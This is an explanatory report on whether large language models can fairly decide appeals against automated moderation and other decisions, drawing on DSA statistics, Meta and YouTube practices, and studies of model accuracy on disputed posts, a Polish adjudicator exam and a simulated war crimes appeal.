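# Can language models judge appeals against automated decisions?

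## What happens when someone appeals an automated decision?

An appeal against an automated decision is a request to review a computer system's decision, such as one to remove a post, suspend an account or refuse an insurance claim. Large platforms receive millions of these requests, often only a few sentences long. Until recently, only a person could make sense of them. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now read them, compare them with a written rule and produce a verdict with reasons. Whether to rely on that verdict depends on what reviewing an appeal involves.

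In this report, the *first decision* is the automated decision being appealed, and the *appellant* is the person who contests it. The *adjudicator* is the person or model that decides the appeal. The adjudicator can *grant* the appeal, which reverses the first decision, or *refuse* it, which leaves that decision in place.

### One suspended account, from start to finish

In an invented case, a football supporter hears a man in the stands shout a slur at her brother. She writes a post that quotes the man word for word and condemns him. The platform bans slurs but exempts people who quote one to condemn it.

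The first decision takes less than a second. The platform runs a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to score how likely a post is to break a rule. The slur pushes the score over the threshold, so the system removes the post and records a strike. The account already has a strike from two years ago for insulting a referee. A second strike triggers suspension, so the system suspends the account without any human review.

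Real systems make this mistake. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, writes in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that people often complain to it about such removals by Meta. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that LLMs of the time also confused using hateful words with mentioning them, and that prompts explaining the difference reduced the errors.

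Next comes a notice with reasons, which European Union law requires under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The legal standard is "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", and *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that no benchmark exists for what that means. Most statements of reasons that platforms file cite a breach of the terms and conditions and stop there. The supporter's notice reads: "We suspended your account because a post broke our rules on hateful conduct." She has to guess whether anyone considered the exemption. Her appeal runs to 120 words:

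> You suspended my account over a post about Saturday's match. A man behind us shouted a slur at my brother, and I wrote down exactly what he said because the club had called it banter. In the next sentence I wrote that nobody should have to hear that word at a football ground. I was reporting abuse, and your own rules allow people to quote a slur in order to condemn it. I have had this account for six years and run our supporters' group from it. If I should have starred out the word, I am sorry, and I will from now on. Please read the whole post and give me my account back. Thank you.

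An adjudicator then reviews the case, with up to four pieces of information: the rule, the post, the account's history and the appeal text. *User Appeals*, by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes some systems that accept only a click from the appellant and others that provide a large free-text field, where people can explain context but can also lie. In one conflict-related case that the Oversight Board examined, Meta's system removed a video and then rejected the user's appeal, both based on a classifier score.

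If the platform refuses and the supporter is in the EU, she can take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body, though hardly anyone does. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 14,989 such disputes in the platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided themselves. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. That figure probably overstates how often the platforms were wrong on the merits. In its *Transparency Report May 2026*, Appeals Centre Europe describes many default decisions, which it makes in the user's favour because the platform never sent the content. Disputes over suspended accounts are a particular problem.

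### Error and clemency

The 120-word appeal contains two different requests. In most of it, the user argues that the suspension was wrong from the start because the post fell under the exemption. The apology near the end is a plea for leniency, which would make sense even if the suspension was right.

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, studied Wikipedia, where appeals succeed mainly through clemency. Volunteer moderators temporarily block editors for offences such as personal attacks, and any moderator can shorten a block on appeal. They did so for 15% of blocked users. According to Wikipedia's guidance, the usual reason is that the user has owned up and convincingly promised to stop, while blocks made in error are "extremely rare". Consistent with this, users who apologised were significantly more likely to get unblocked. Users whose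 blocks were shortened were also less likely to offend again, although the median reduction was only 22 hours. The study is observational, so the moderators may have picked out users who would have behaved anyway.

People set those blocks and had to cite a reason in public. A classifier's suspensions have no such check, so there is no reason to expect errors to be rare among them. The same two grounds appear in school admissions. In a survey for *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), appeal panel members listed mistakes in applying the admission criteria and cases where the harm to the child outweighed the harm to the school.

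An adjudicator has to know whether it is ruling on a claim of error or a request for clemency. A claim of error depends on the post and the rule. The apology is irrelevant, and an adjudicator that reads "I am sorry" as a confession will make a mistake. In a request for clemency, the old strike and the promise both count, and much of the evidence is the appellant's own words. Wikipedia's blocking policy allows early release for a user who "appears to have learned from the matter", a judgment about sincerity that nobody can check against a record.

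### Looking again, or looking at more

A review can repeat the original process or bring in something new. Repeating the process takes little effort and keeps the two stages consistent. TSPA warns that when the stages apply different standards, a platform can repeatedly restore and revoke the same penalty. But if the original process caused the mistake, a rerun will probably reproduce it, as when the same classifier gives the supporter's post the same score.

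Gathering new information takes time and staff, and using it requires guidelines, but it seems to lead to most corrections, at least in one setting. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) studies appeals by sellers on a large online marketplace, where a second reviewer re-examines appeals that a first reviewer has rejected. Second reviewers often reversed the outcome because they had checked more, for instance by validating an invoice or consulting a supplier database, rather than because they reasoned better over the same file. Cases that ended in a reversal involved 144% more checks on average. The paper warns that an LLM asked to predict the second reviewer's decision from the first reviewer's partial evidence tends to invent support, such as by asserting that a supplier's documents appear authentic when nobody has verified them. It proposes allowing a request for more information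 as a third outcome, alongside granting or refusing the appeal.

The supporter's case is easier than a seller's in this respect because the platform already has the decisive evidence, which is the rest of her post. Only her word supports the story about her brother, but the exemption does not depend on that story.

### What the model does

Moderation in general is moving from classifiers to LLMs. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) cites the retirement of Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring online language, as a sign of this change. The change makes a large difference for appeals because older classifiers turn a post into a score and can't weigh an argument about it. An LLM accepts any text, so the operator can give it the whole case file.

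An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to give a verdict or score on some material. For the suspended account, the prompt would start with an instruction to decide whether the first decision was correct under the rule. The rule and its exemption would follow, then the post, the account's record, the platform's stated reason and the 120-word appeal. The model answers in a fixed format that other software can read, with a verdict of grant or refuse and a few sentences of reasons. A good answer would grant the appeal, cite the exemption and point to the sentence in which the supporter condemns the slur. The appeal is the only part of the prompt written to get a particular verdict.

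When a model explains a decision it has already made, the explanation may be a poor guide to what produced the decision. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) lists unfaithful explanations among the risks of using LLMs in moderation. In the set-up of *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), the model first reads the policy and a post and returns its decision. It is then prompted to write two or three sentences of explanation, with verbatim quotes from the policy, and to leave out its reasoning process and any alternatives it considered. A person can still check the quotes against the policy.

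How much rides on the verdict depends on the model's role, of which there are broadly three:

- **Sorting.** The model reads incoming appeals and sets their order or destination, for example by sending hard cases to experts.
- **Drafting.** The model summarises the file, finds the relevant clause and proposes a verdict or a reply, and a person makes the decision.
- **Deciding.** The model's verdict takes effect without a person.

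Kath and colleagues mostly describe the first two roles, with human effort reserved for cases that depend on cultural context or unclear intent. TSPA is similarly cautious about any automation in appeals. It says automation is often limited to prioritising appeals, making the decisions with the least impact on users and refusing people who have abused the system. It gives two reasons: appeals exist to catch mistakes made elsewhere, and there are too few of them to train a system on. LLMs weaken only the second reason, since they can work from a written rule without thousands of past appeals. The roles also overlap in practice, because a model that sorts an appeal into a queue nobody reads has in effect refused it.

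### Two kinds of mistake and one misleading number

A *wrongful refusal* is an appeal refused even though the first decision was wrong under the rules, as when the supporter stays locked out. A *wrongful grant* is an appeal granted even though the first decision was correct under the rules. This would happen if the man who shouted the slur posted it as an insult, lost his account and then persuaded the reviewer to restore it. An operator that allows clemency should record appeals granted for that reason separately, or they will look like wrongful grants.

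The statistics that companies usually publish show neither mistake. They give the *overturn rate*, the share of decided appeals that are granted. Over the DSA's first two years, platforms reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The wide spread between companies is a reason not to treat such a figure as an error rate. In Maynard's data, the rate runs from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the retailer SHEIN.

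The share of decisions that people appeal also varies. Dividing Maynard's complaint counts by the number of statements of reasons each platform filed in the same half-year gives a rough estimate for platforms. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) tallies those statements. The estimate is rough because some complaints come from people who reported a post that stayed up, and because the platforms' filings are inconsistent. US health insurance offers a comparison, though not all of its first decisions are automated. The insurance figures come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* and from AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*, a hospital association's summary of another KFF analysis.

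| First decisions | Share appealed | Overturn rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, EU, late 2025 | about 9% | 46.2% | Maynard; Trujillo and colleagues |
| YouTube, EU, late 2025 | about 14% | 9.6% | Maynard; Trujillo and colleagues |
| Snapchat, EU, late 2025 | about 5% | 11.8% | Maynard; Trujillo and colleagues |
| Denied claims, US marketplace health plans, 2024 | under 1% | 34% | KFF |
| Denied prior authorisations, US Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | AHA |

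The overturn rate is a poor measure of how accurately appeals are decided. Suppose a platform suspends 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them wrongly. A fifth of the wrongly suspended owners appeal (200 people), and so do 2% of the rightly suspended (180). A perfect adjudicator grants 200 of the 380 appeals, an overturn rate of 53%. If the platform replaces its appeal form with a single button and a fifth of the rightly suspended owners appeal as well (1,800 people), the same adjudicator grants 200 of 2,000 appeals, and the rate falls to 10%. An adjudicator that granted 200 of the original 380 appeals at random would also have a rate of 53%, but with about 95 wrongful grants and 95 wrongful refusals.

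The form does have an effect. In *AppealMod*, Atreja et al. (2023) put about half of 880 ban appeals through a longer process. Moderators granted 42 of those and 48 of the rest, a difference chance could easily explain, and the appellants who gave up along the way were mostly those with poor prospects. It is harder to say who appeals in the first place. TSPA holds that most appellants sincerely believe they did nothing wrong and that deliberate bad actors seldom appeal. YouTube evidently disagrees, since it accounts for about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in Maynard's half-year of data.

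Granted appeals still carry information. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, treat them as a floor. If *R* is the number of removals reversed on appeal, and *ε* the share of those reversals that did not correct a real error (goodwill, new evidence, a mistaken grant), then the number of wrongful removals *F* satisfies

*F* ≥ (1 − *ε*) × *R*.

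Reversals that correct real errors set a minimum for the number of wrong decisions, *F*. This holds regardless of who chose to appeal, since wrong decisions that nobody appeals can only add to *F*. In the paper's example, a platform that promised an error rate of at most 3% removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. It has broken its promise unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were not real corrections. A low number of reversals, however, does not show that the original decisions were good, because a platform can lower that number by granting fewer appeals.

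Agarwal and colleagues suggest measuring *ε* by having reviewers decide a sample of granted appeals again without seeing the outcome. An operator that wants to know how often it wrongly refuses appeals would have to do the same with appeals it refused.

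## Where do language models already handle appeals?

Companies and public bodies openly use language models to guide people through appeals and to draft decisions for a person to sign. It is harder to tell whether models also decide appeals alone. Meta and YouTube both say that people review appeals, at least those against account closures, but many users who lost accounts believe that software rejected their appeals. Most of the public evidence concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

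### Meta's plan

On March 19, 2026, Meta (2026) announced a support assistant, a chatbot that typically responds in under five seconds. The company also said that over the next few years it would shift to "more advanced AI systems" for enforcing its content rules and give less work to outside contractors.

The assistant can show users why Meta removed a post, what appeal options they have and where an appeal stands. These functions help people file appeals, but Meta doesn't say in its announcement that the assistant can grant them. The assistant can also make some account changes, such as resetting passwords, an ability that attackers exploited in May 2026 to take over Instagram accounts. Meta reports that most users who left feedback had a positive experience, but probably few of them had lost an account, because at launch Meta offered login help only in selected cases in the US and Canada.

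LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine* reports that an AI system at Meta suspended the Facebook page of the *Gazeta de Vargem Grande*, a small Brazilian newspaper with 45,000 followers, after flagging three of its job listings as fraudulent. The newspaper's managers said they had checked the openings with the companies before publishing them. Brazilian journalists with suspended accounts reported endless loops with Meta's support chatbot and no way to reach a person who could help.

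Meta is quickly moving content review from people to LLMs. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that LLMs have already taken over half of the review requests that used to go to people. Meta wants them to handle 90% of requests for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Hutchinson's (2026) headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, refers to staff, but the article is about 90% of the tasks. None of these reports separates appeals from first reviews, so LLMs could be reading anywhere from none to nearly all of Meta's appeals.

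According to heise online's account of the *Financial Times* reporting, Meta trained its moderation models partly on decisions that human reviewers had made on appeal. TSPA's worry that appeals are too few to train a system on evidently doesn't apply to a company of this size. But if models also decided the appeals, Meta would have fewer new human decisions to train on, and would increasingly train later models on the decisions of earlier ones.

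### Who reads an appeal at Meta

Meta's clearest promise is in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a separate page that it updated on the day of the announcement. The page lists "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the tasks reserved for people. In the announcement, Meta says only that people "will continue to play a key role" in how it makes such decisions.

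The two phrases could describe different arrangements. A reviewer who glances at a model's recommendation and approves it has made the final decision. A team that audits a sample of refusals each month plays a key role but may never see a particular appellant's case. Neither document says whether a model reads the appeal first, whether the reviewer sees its recommendation, how long the reviewer spends or how often the reviewer and the model disagree.

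Meta promises less about appeals over removed posts. It writes that users "can still appeal that decision", but doesn't say who or what reads the appeal. This matters for accounts too, because strikes from removed posts add up to suspensions. The football supporter from the invented case could expect a person to make the final decision on her suspension, but she would have had no such assurance if she had appealed earlier, against the removal alone.

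The one well-documented case of software rejecting an appeal without human review is the Oversight Board case mentioned earlier, about a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. This happened in 2023, during a crisis for which Meta had lowered its removal thresholds, and the software was of the older kind, not an LLM. It is not publicly known whether Meta now uses LLMs to reject appeals.

Press reports sometimes overstate what the documents say. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta said in March it would give AI more power "to handle the appeals". The announcement does not say this, and it suggests the opposite for closed accounts.

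### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

Meta justifies the change mainly with two figures. In a statement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), the company claims that its new systems make on average "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, both figures come from tests that Meta has run since March.

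If the numbers are right, they show a real improvement, because a system that finds more violations usually removes more innocent posts too. But the first number is relative to the human error rate, which Meta's statement doesn't give. The model would get 87 of every 1,000 decisions wrong if reviewers get 100 wrong, but only about 9 if reviewers get 10 wrong.

An average over all enforcement is also weak evidence of how well a model would judge appeals. Spam and obvious scams are common and fairly easy to identify, so a model could beat people on average only because of them, while doing worse on quoted slurs and satire, the sort of posts people have good reason to appeal.

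Whether a decision counts as a mistake depends on the standard it is compared with. Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only once it has consistently outperformed the current methods. This procedure is sensible, but it would be easier to evaluate if Meta published the results by language and type of violation, and reported appeals separately.

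In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta does give one absolute figure, reporting that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That is a percentage of everything posted, hundreds of billions of items, nearly all of which no one considered removing. For 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals, though the true number may be far lower because Meta gives only an upper limit. The figure doesn't show what share of *removals* were wrong, which is what an appellant would want to know. Meta also reports that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals during a "very brief period" in late 2025.

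### What employees told the *Guardian*

In November 2026, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the same change was "a mess". According to Harrison Dupré's account of the interviews, they said the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Layoffs had left "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff. One employee had tried to report a problem to certain teams and found they no longer existed.

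The complaint most relevant to appeals is about getting help after a mistake. One employee said that getting help with a nuanced case is "so much more difficult now," even for someone who knows people at the company. Other employees had told the *Financial Times* that Meta was introducing the models too fast and without adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejects this criticism, according to heise online.

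These are anonymous accounts from people whose colleagues have lost their jobs to the change, and they include no error rates. They are compatible with Meta's numbers, because average accuracy can rise while accuracy on hard cases falls, and a company can make fewer mistakes while taking longer to fix them.

Outside counts are also inconclusive. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month. But the group can only record the takedowns it learns of, and publicity about wrongful bans presumably brings in more reports. Meta denies any political bias in its enforcement.

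### Refusals within minutes

Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts on September 24, 2026. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), drawing on CBC News and Canadian Press coverage, reports that she pressed the appeal button and learned within minutes that Meta had closed her case and would not allow another appeal. The only reason she got for losing the Facebook account was that it "doesn't follow our rules". She could reach only chatbots. When the Canadian Press asked Meta about the case, the company pointed to a support blog post.

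When the Oversight Board took its first case about a permanently closed account, it received more than 750 eligible public comments, largely from users who didn't understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board notes their frustration at appeals being refused "within moments of submission", but calls the reports anecdotal. One commenter in the Board's *Public Comments Portal* wrote that the appeal "feels like a second automated step", but acknowledged being unable to verify other users' reports.

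A refusal within minutes probably came from software. A person can read a short appeal in a minute, but only if someone is free when it arrives, and platforms with millions of appeals normally have queues. The software may not have been a language model, though. A fixed rule that bars appeals for certain offences, or a second run of the original classifier, would look the same to the user. The Oversight Board observes that many of the complaints seem to involve violations for which Meta closes an account after a single offence, which would fit a fixed rule fairly well. TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’* attributes the closing of Ault's case to Meta's AI, but the details she gave don't establish that.

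Slow refusals are even harder to interpret. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, waited a week before Meta refused her appeal and told her she could not request another review. Constantin, relaying the *New York Times*, treats this as an automated refusal, but a person with a backlog might also take about a week. Meta's spokesman said older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases are poor evidence against the new models, but his answer doesn't establish who or what refused the appeals.

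Some of the bans were still clearly wrong. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta then banned her over alleged child abuse material. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn. According to Constantin, nothing worked until the *Times* intervened. The facts that cleared her concerned who controlled the accounts, and neither a model nor a person could have found them by rereading the posts. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

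The Oversight Board's position is more moderate than the petition's. It writes that an appeal is not effective if it runs "the same decision through the same automated process". The Board wants platforms to use advances in AI for more accurate reviews that consider the user's written submission, and to prioritize human review in borderline cases.

### YouTube

YouTube's promise of manual review is broader than Meta's and meets the same disbelief. On November 8, 2025, its support team wrote to a creator who had been waiting since October 1, "Appeals are manually reviewed". PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* contrasts this with other creators' reports that month of refusals within minutes. In some cases, support staff told creators they would get their channels back, and YouTube terminated the channels again hours later.

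Both accounts could be true if software sorts the appeals first, rejects some immediately and passes the rest to people. TSPA describes such a practice for users who have abused the appeals system. YouTube has not described its process this way. For first decisions, YouTube says that automation acts alone only when confidence is high and otherwise sends the content to a trained reviewer. YouTube gives no comparable threshold for appeals.

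Under pressure, YouTube staff reviewed hundreds of social media posts and the channels behind them, outside the normal workflow. On November 13, the company reported that it had left the vast majority of terminations in place and reversed only a handful, though PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* gives no exact counts. The result suggests that public complaints are a poor guide to how many bans are wrong, since most people who complained had lost their channels under the rules as YouTube reads them. But YouTube was reviewing its own decisions, and nobody outside the company has repeated the review.

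Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns* reports that YouTube terminated about 12 million channels in 2025, mostly for spam, scams and other deceptive content. Some automation is hard to avoid at that scale. YouTube repeated that human reviewers take part in complex cases and in reviewing appeals, which is again a weaker claim than saying that they make the decisions.

### Drafts that a person signs

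Outside social media, language models that draft decisions are easier to find, because the procedure usually requires a named person to issue the decision. Nevada's unemployment agency contracted with Google in 2024 for a system that reads the transcript of an appeal hearing and drafts a ruling. The claimant speaks to a person at the hearing before the system drafts anything, and a human referee checks the draft before the agency issues it.

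The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers commercial disputes, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction cases that the parties argue on documents alone. The system sets out each side's claims, lets the parties correct its understanding of them, and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. These cases are not appeals, because there is no earlier decision to reverse. The parties can see how the model has interpreted their case before anyone decides it, a step that the platforms lack.

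In both systems the responsibility is clear on paper. How much the signature is worth depends on how often the person changes the draft.

### How many appeals there are

Companies want help with appeals because they receive so many. The Oversight Board reports that in February 2024 Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under just one of its policies, the hate speech rules. Reading them at one minute each would take about 117,000 hours, a month's work for more than 700 full-time reviewers.

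| Appeals | Number | Overturn rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-court disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, early 2025 | over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases | European Commission |
| Out-of-court disputes, all platforms, late 2025 | 7,770 decided | 85.5% | Maynard |
| Removals of one cartoon by Meta | 215 | 98% | Oversight Board |

The jump from 52% to 85.5% within a year is probably due more to default decisions and to which platforms each count includes than to worse moderation.

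The cartoon depicted police violence in Colombia. A human reviewer wrongly added it to Meta's bank of banned images, and software then removed every copy it found. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet Meta left the image in the bank and kept removing new copies until the case reached the Oversight Board. A more accurate model in place of the adjudicators would have changed almost nothing, because they had already decided nearly every appeal correctly and nobody used their decisions to correct the bank.

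Appellants are willing to supply information. On the Oversight Board's advice, Meta let people who appealed against hate speech removals indicate what kind of post they had written. In February 2024, eight out of ten did so. Of these, one in three (roughly 1.9 million people) chose "it was a joke", and one in five (roughly 1.1 million) said they had meant to raise awareness, as the football supporter could have done. The Board gives no figures on how many were telling the truth, or on whether those who added context won more often.

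Independent checks are weakest for closed accounts, even though Meta makes its strongest promise of a human decision in these cases. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes over accounts suspended within the previous six months, and these were the most common complaint it received in the year to March 2026. To review a ban, the centre needs the content that led to it. Meta supplied that content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases, or about 2%, according to centre figures reported by MyJoyOnline. Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints about platforms in 2025, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, most often about platforms restricting accounts, content or services without properly explaining why. It has opened 26 proceedings, several of them about the duty to give reasons and how platforms handle complaints internally.

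## How often would a model decide an appeal correctly?

The evidence on accuracy is mostly indirect. Researchers have tested language models on disputed posts, on an entrance exam for appeal adjudicators and on a simulated war crimes appeal, but rarely on real appeals in the appellants' own words. The studies also take their answer keys from different sources.

### What counts as correct

A model is wrong when it grants or refuses an appeal contrary to the written rule, but applying the rule can require judgment. If a rule bans slurs but allows people to quote them to condemn them, for example, someone has to judge whether a given sentence does that. Most studies therefore measure how often a model agrees with people, who may be expert reviewers or members of the community where the post appeared.

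These standards can conflict. *Policy Over Purpose* audits how LLMs treat reclaimed slurs, words that members of a targeted group use among themselves without hostility. It compares the models' decisions with human judgments and with moderation systems' stated policies. A model that enforces a flat ban on such a word is correct under the rule, but everyone in the conversation may think the decision is wrong.

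A model's accuracy also varies between communities. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) and asked it which comments to remove. In the median forum, it agreed with the volunteer moderators on 64% of comments. Agreement was 81.5% in a forum about films and 38.5% in one for questions to scientists. In a forum for sexual images, the model often flagged the sexual content that members had come for. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the spread suggests that an accuracy figure from one community may not hold in another.

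### Why appeals are harder than first decisions

Most posts are harmless, and leaving them alone counts toward a moderation system's accuracy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* sampled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged that only 2.7% broke the network's rules. A system that flagged nothing would have been right about 97.3% of the posts.

An appeal happens only when a system flags something and its author objects, so appeals exclude the easy posts that nobody flagged and probably many blatant violations whose authors don't bother to appeal. Quoted slurs, satire and borderline nudity therefore make up a larger share of appeals than of all posts. Some appeals also depend on facts outside the case file, like the supplier records that reviewers had to check in Du and colleagues' marketplace cases.

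People find the borderline cases hard too. Two annotators in the Bluesky study agreed well on the full set of 4,000 posts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Two of the researchers then judged which decision was better on only the posts that two models had labeled differently. Their kappa was only 0.27. When one model had labeled a post rude and the other safe, the researchers preferred the same decision only 40% of the time.

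Not every appeal is hard, however. A crude filter makes crude mistakes, and almost any reader could correct those.

### Disputed decisions on 24 subreddits

The largest study of contested moderation, *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), contains both kinds of case. It covers five years of public logs from 24 subreddits, with 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content. About one in seven decisions belonged to a disputed case, meaning one in which at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same comment. These subreddits had chosen to publish their logs and are mostly political or controversial, so the share may be lower elsewhere on Reddit.

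Many disputes began with a bot. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched "tren", a term on the forum's list for a banned topic. When a bot acted first and a person had the last word, the person restored something the bot had removed 93% of the time. These cases are the closest in the study to a granted appeal against an automated decision. Other disputes were between people, often over trolling or brigading, in which users of one forum descend on another. Those disputes usually depend on what the poster intended.

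The researchers then gave 24,000 of the comments to six models from 2024 and 2025, the newest of which was GPT-5 Mini. They gave each model the comment and the forum's name, description and rules, and asked it to approve or remove the comment. The last action in the log counted as the correct answer.

The study reports macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for removals with the F1 score for approvals. For removals, F1 combines precision (the share of a model's removals that were right) and recall (the share of comments deserving removal that it removed). The set was evenly split overall, so a coin toss would score about 0.5.

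| Type of case | Macro-F1 across the six models |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, only people involved | 0.58–0.61 |
| Disputed, a bot involved | 0.56–0.60 |
| Disputed, only people involved | 0.39–0.52 |
| Undisputed, a bot involved | 0.38–0.51 |

Models did almost as well on cases where people had corrected a bot (second row) as on undisputed human decisions, which is encouraging for automated appeals, but all the scores are low. This is probably partly because the models had little information. They did not see the conversation around a comment, and almost 40% of the comments in the logs were there because moderators had put a whole thread under review, so the wording of those comments may have had little to do with their removal.

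Alipour and colleagues suggest that better models may not help much, because disputes between people are inherently hard. They support this with a measure called pointwise V-information (PVI). For a comment *x* with final outcome *y*,

PVI = log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*) − log₂ *p*(*y*),

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a trained model gives the true outcome after reading the comment, and *p*(*y*) is the probability without reading it. If reading the comment raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the PVI is about 0.68. A negative value means that the text pointed the wrong way. Values were lower for disputes between people than for undisputed human decisions, and higher for cases in which people had corrected a bot.

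This evidence is weaker than it seems. The probabilities came from RoBERTa-large, a small and old language model, so the measure captures what was hard for RoBERTa reading a single comment. A stronger model with the whole thread might do much better. An appeal could also help, because commenters can use it to explain what they meant, and none of the six models saw one.

Disagreement among moderators still limits how accurate any model can be, because the final outcome then depends partly on who happened to act last. Moderators who reversed a colleague had on average 51 days more experience, which is only a modest reason to treat the last decision as the correct one.

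The best model, Llama 70B, also agreed with moderators slightly more often when they removed a comment than when they approved it, by about four percentage points. In an appeals system, this gap would mean more wrongful refusals.

### An examination for appeal adjudicators

Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears appeals over public procurement, for example from a company that thinks an authority wrongly rejected its bid. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the chamber's 2025 entrance examination: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller Polish model. The models had the same time limits as human candidates but, unlike them, could search statutes and past rulings. Members of the official jury marked the models' answers.

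The models were very good at finding facts in a file. On 101 cases, drawn largely from the chamber's own decisions, GPT-4.1 correctly identified details such as the filing date, the fee paid and the start of the deadline period about 98% of the time. Ordinary software did the rest of the formal check, calculating the deadline and assembling the standard sentences.

All three models scored below the pass mark of 50 out of 100 when writing a judgment. The researchers also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, mark the same judgments using the official criteria and a reference answer.

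| Model | Analysis of facts (of 30) | Legal provisions (of 30) | Jury's total | GPT-4o's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 0 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 85 |

The models had trouble with facts as well as law. They could find a date, but they got few marks for connecting facts into an argument. One examiner noted that GPT-4.1's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". GPT-4.1 discussed a legal problem that the case did not contain, and Claude cited articles of law that do not exist.

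The marks don't measure how often a model would reach the wrong verdict, because each model wrote only one judgment on one case and the examination gives far more weight to reasoning than to the outcome. Claude's outcome was largely correct. Most platform appeals also require much less law, often one rule and a few exemptions. The result gives more reason to distrust a model's written justification than its verdict. The models are also more than a year old.

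### Is agreement with judges the right test?

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, repeated an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges and later on 91 students. Participants decide a simulated appeal by a military leader convicted of aiding war crimes. The legal question is whether his help had to be specifically directed at the crimes. Half receive a precedent that supports the conviction, and half receive one that supports reversing it. The defendant's character also varies, though it has no bearing on the legal question. He is either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal.

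GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It tended to follow the precedent, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges tended to be swayed by the defendant's character and not significantly by the precedent. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o upheld that conviction every time, while only about 40% of the judges did. The students decided much like GPT-4o.

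Posner and Saran ran 14 further tests, with other settings and newer models up to Gemini 3 Pro, and in 12 of them the verdicts were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and showed no effect of sympathy, so it was fairly good at applying the law without favour. But it agreed with the judges less than any other model tested, and its rate of confirming convictions differed from theirs by about 60 percentage points on average.

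Posner and Saran reject the idea that the models are simply better judges, mainly because it would imply that students are better judges than professionals. They think experienced judges know when following a rule would produce a bad result, and that this flexibility keeps the law tolerable.

This argument seems hasty, because students could be better at applying a precedent in a short exercise and still be worse at the rest of a judge's job. The judges' verdicts are also an unreliable guide to the correct answer. Only about eight judges decided each version, and they confirmed convictions more often when the precedent weighed against confirming them. Three of the 31 judges gave reasons that contradicted their own verdict.

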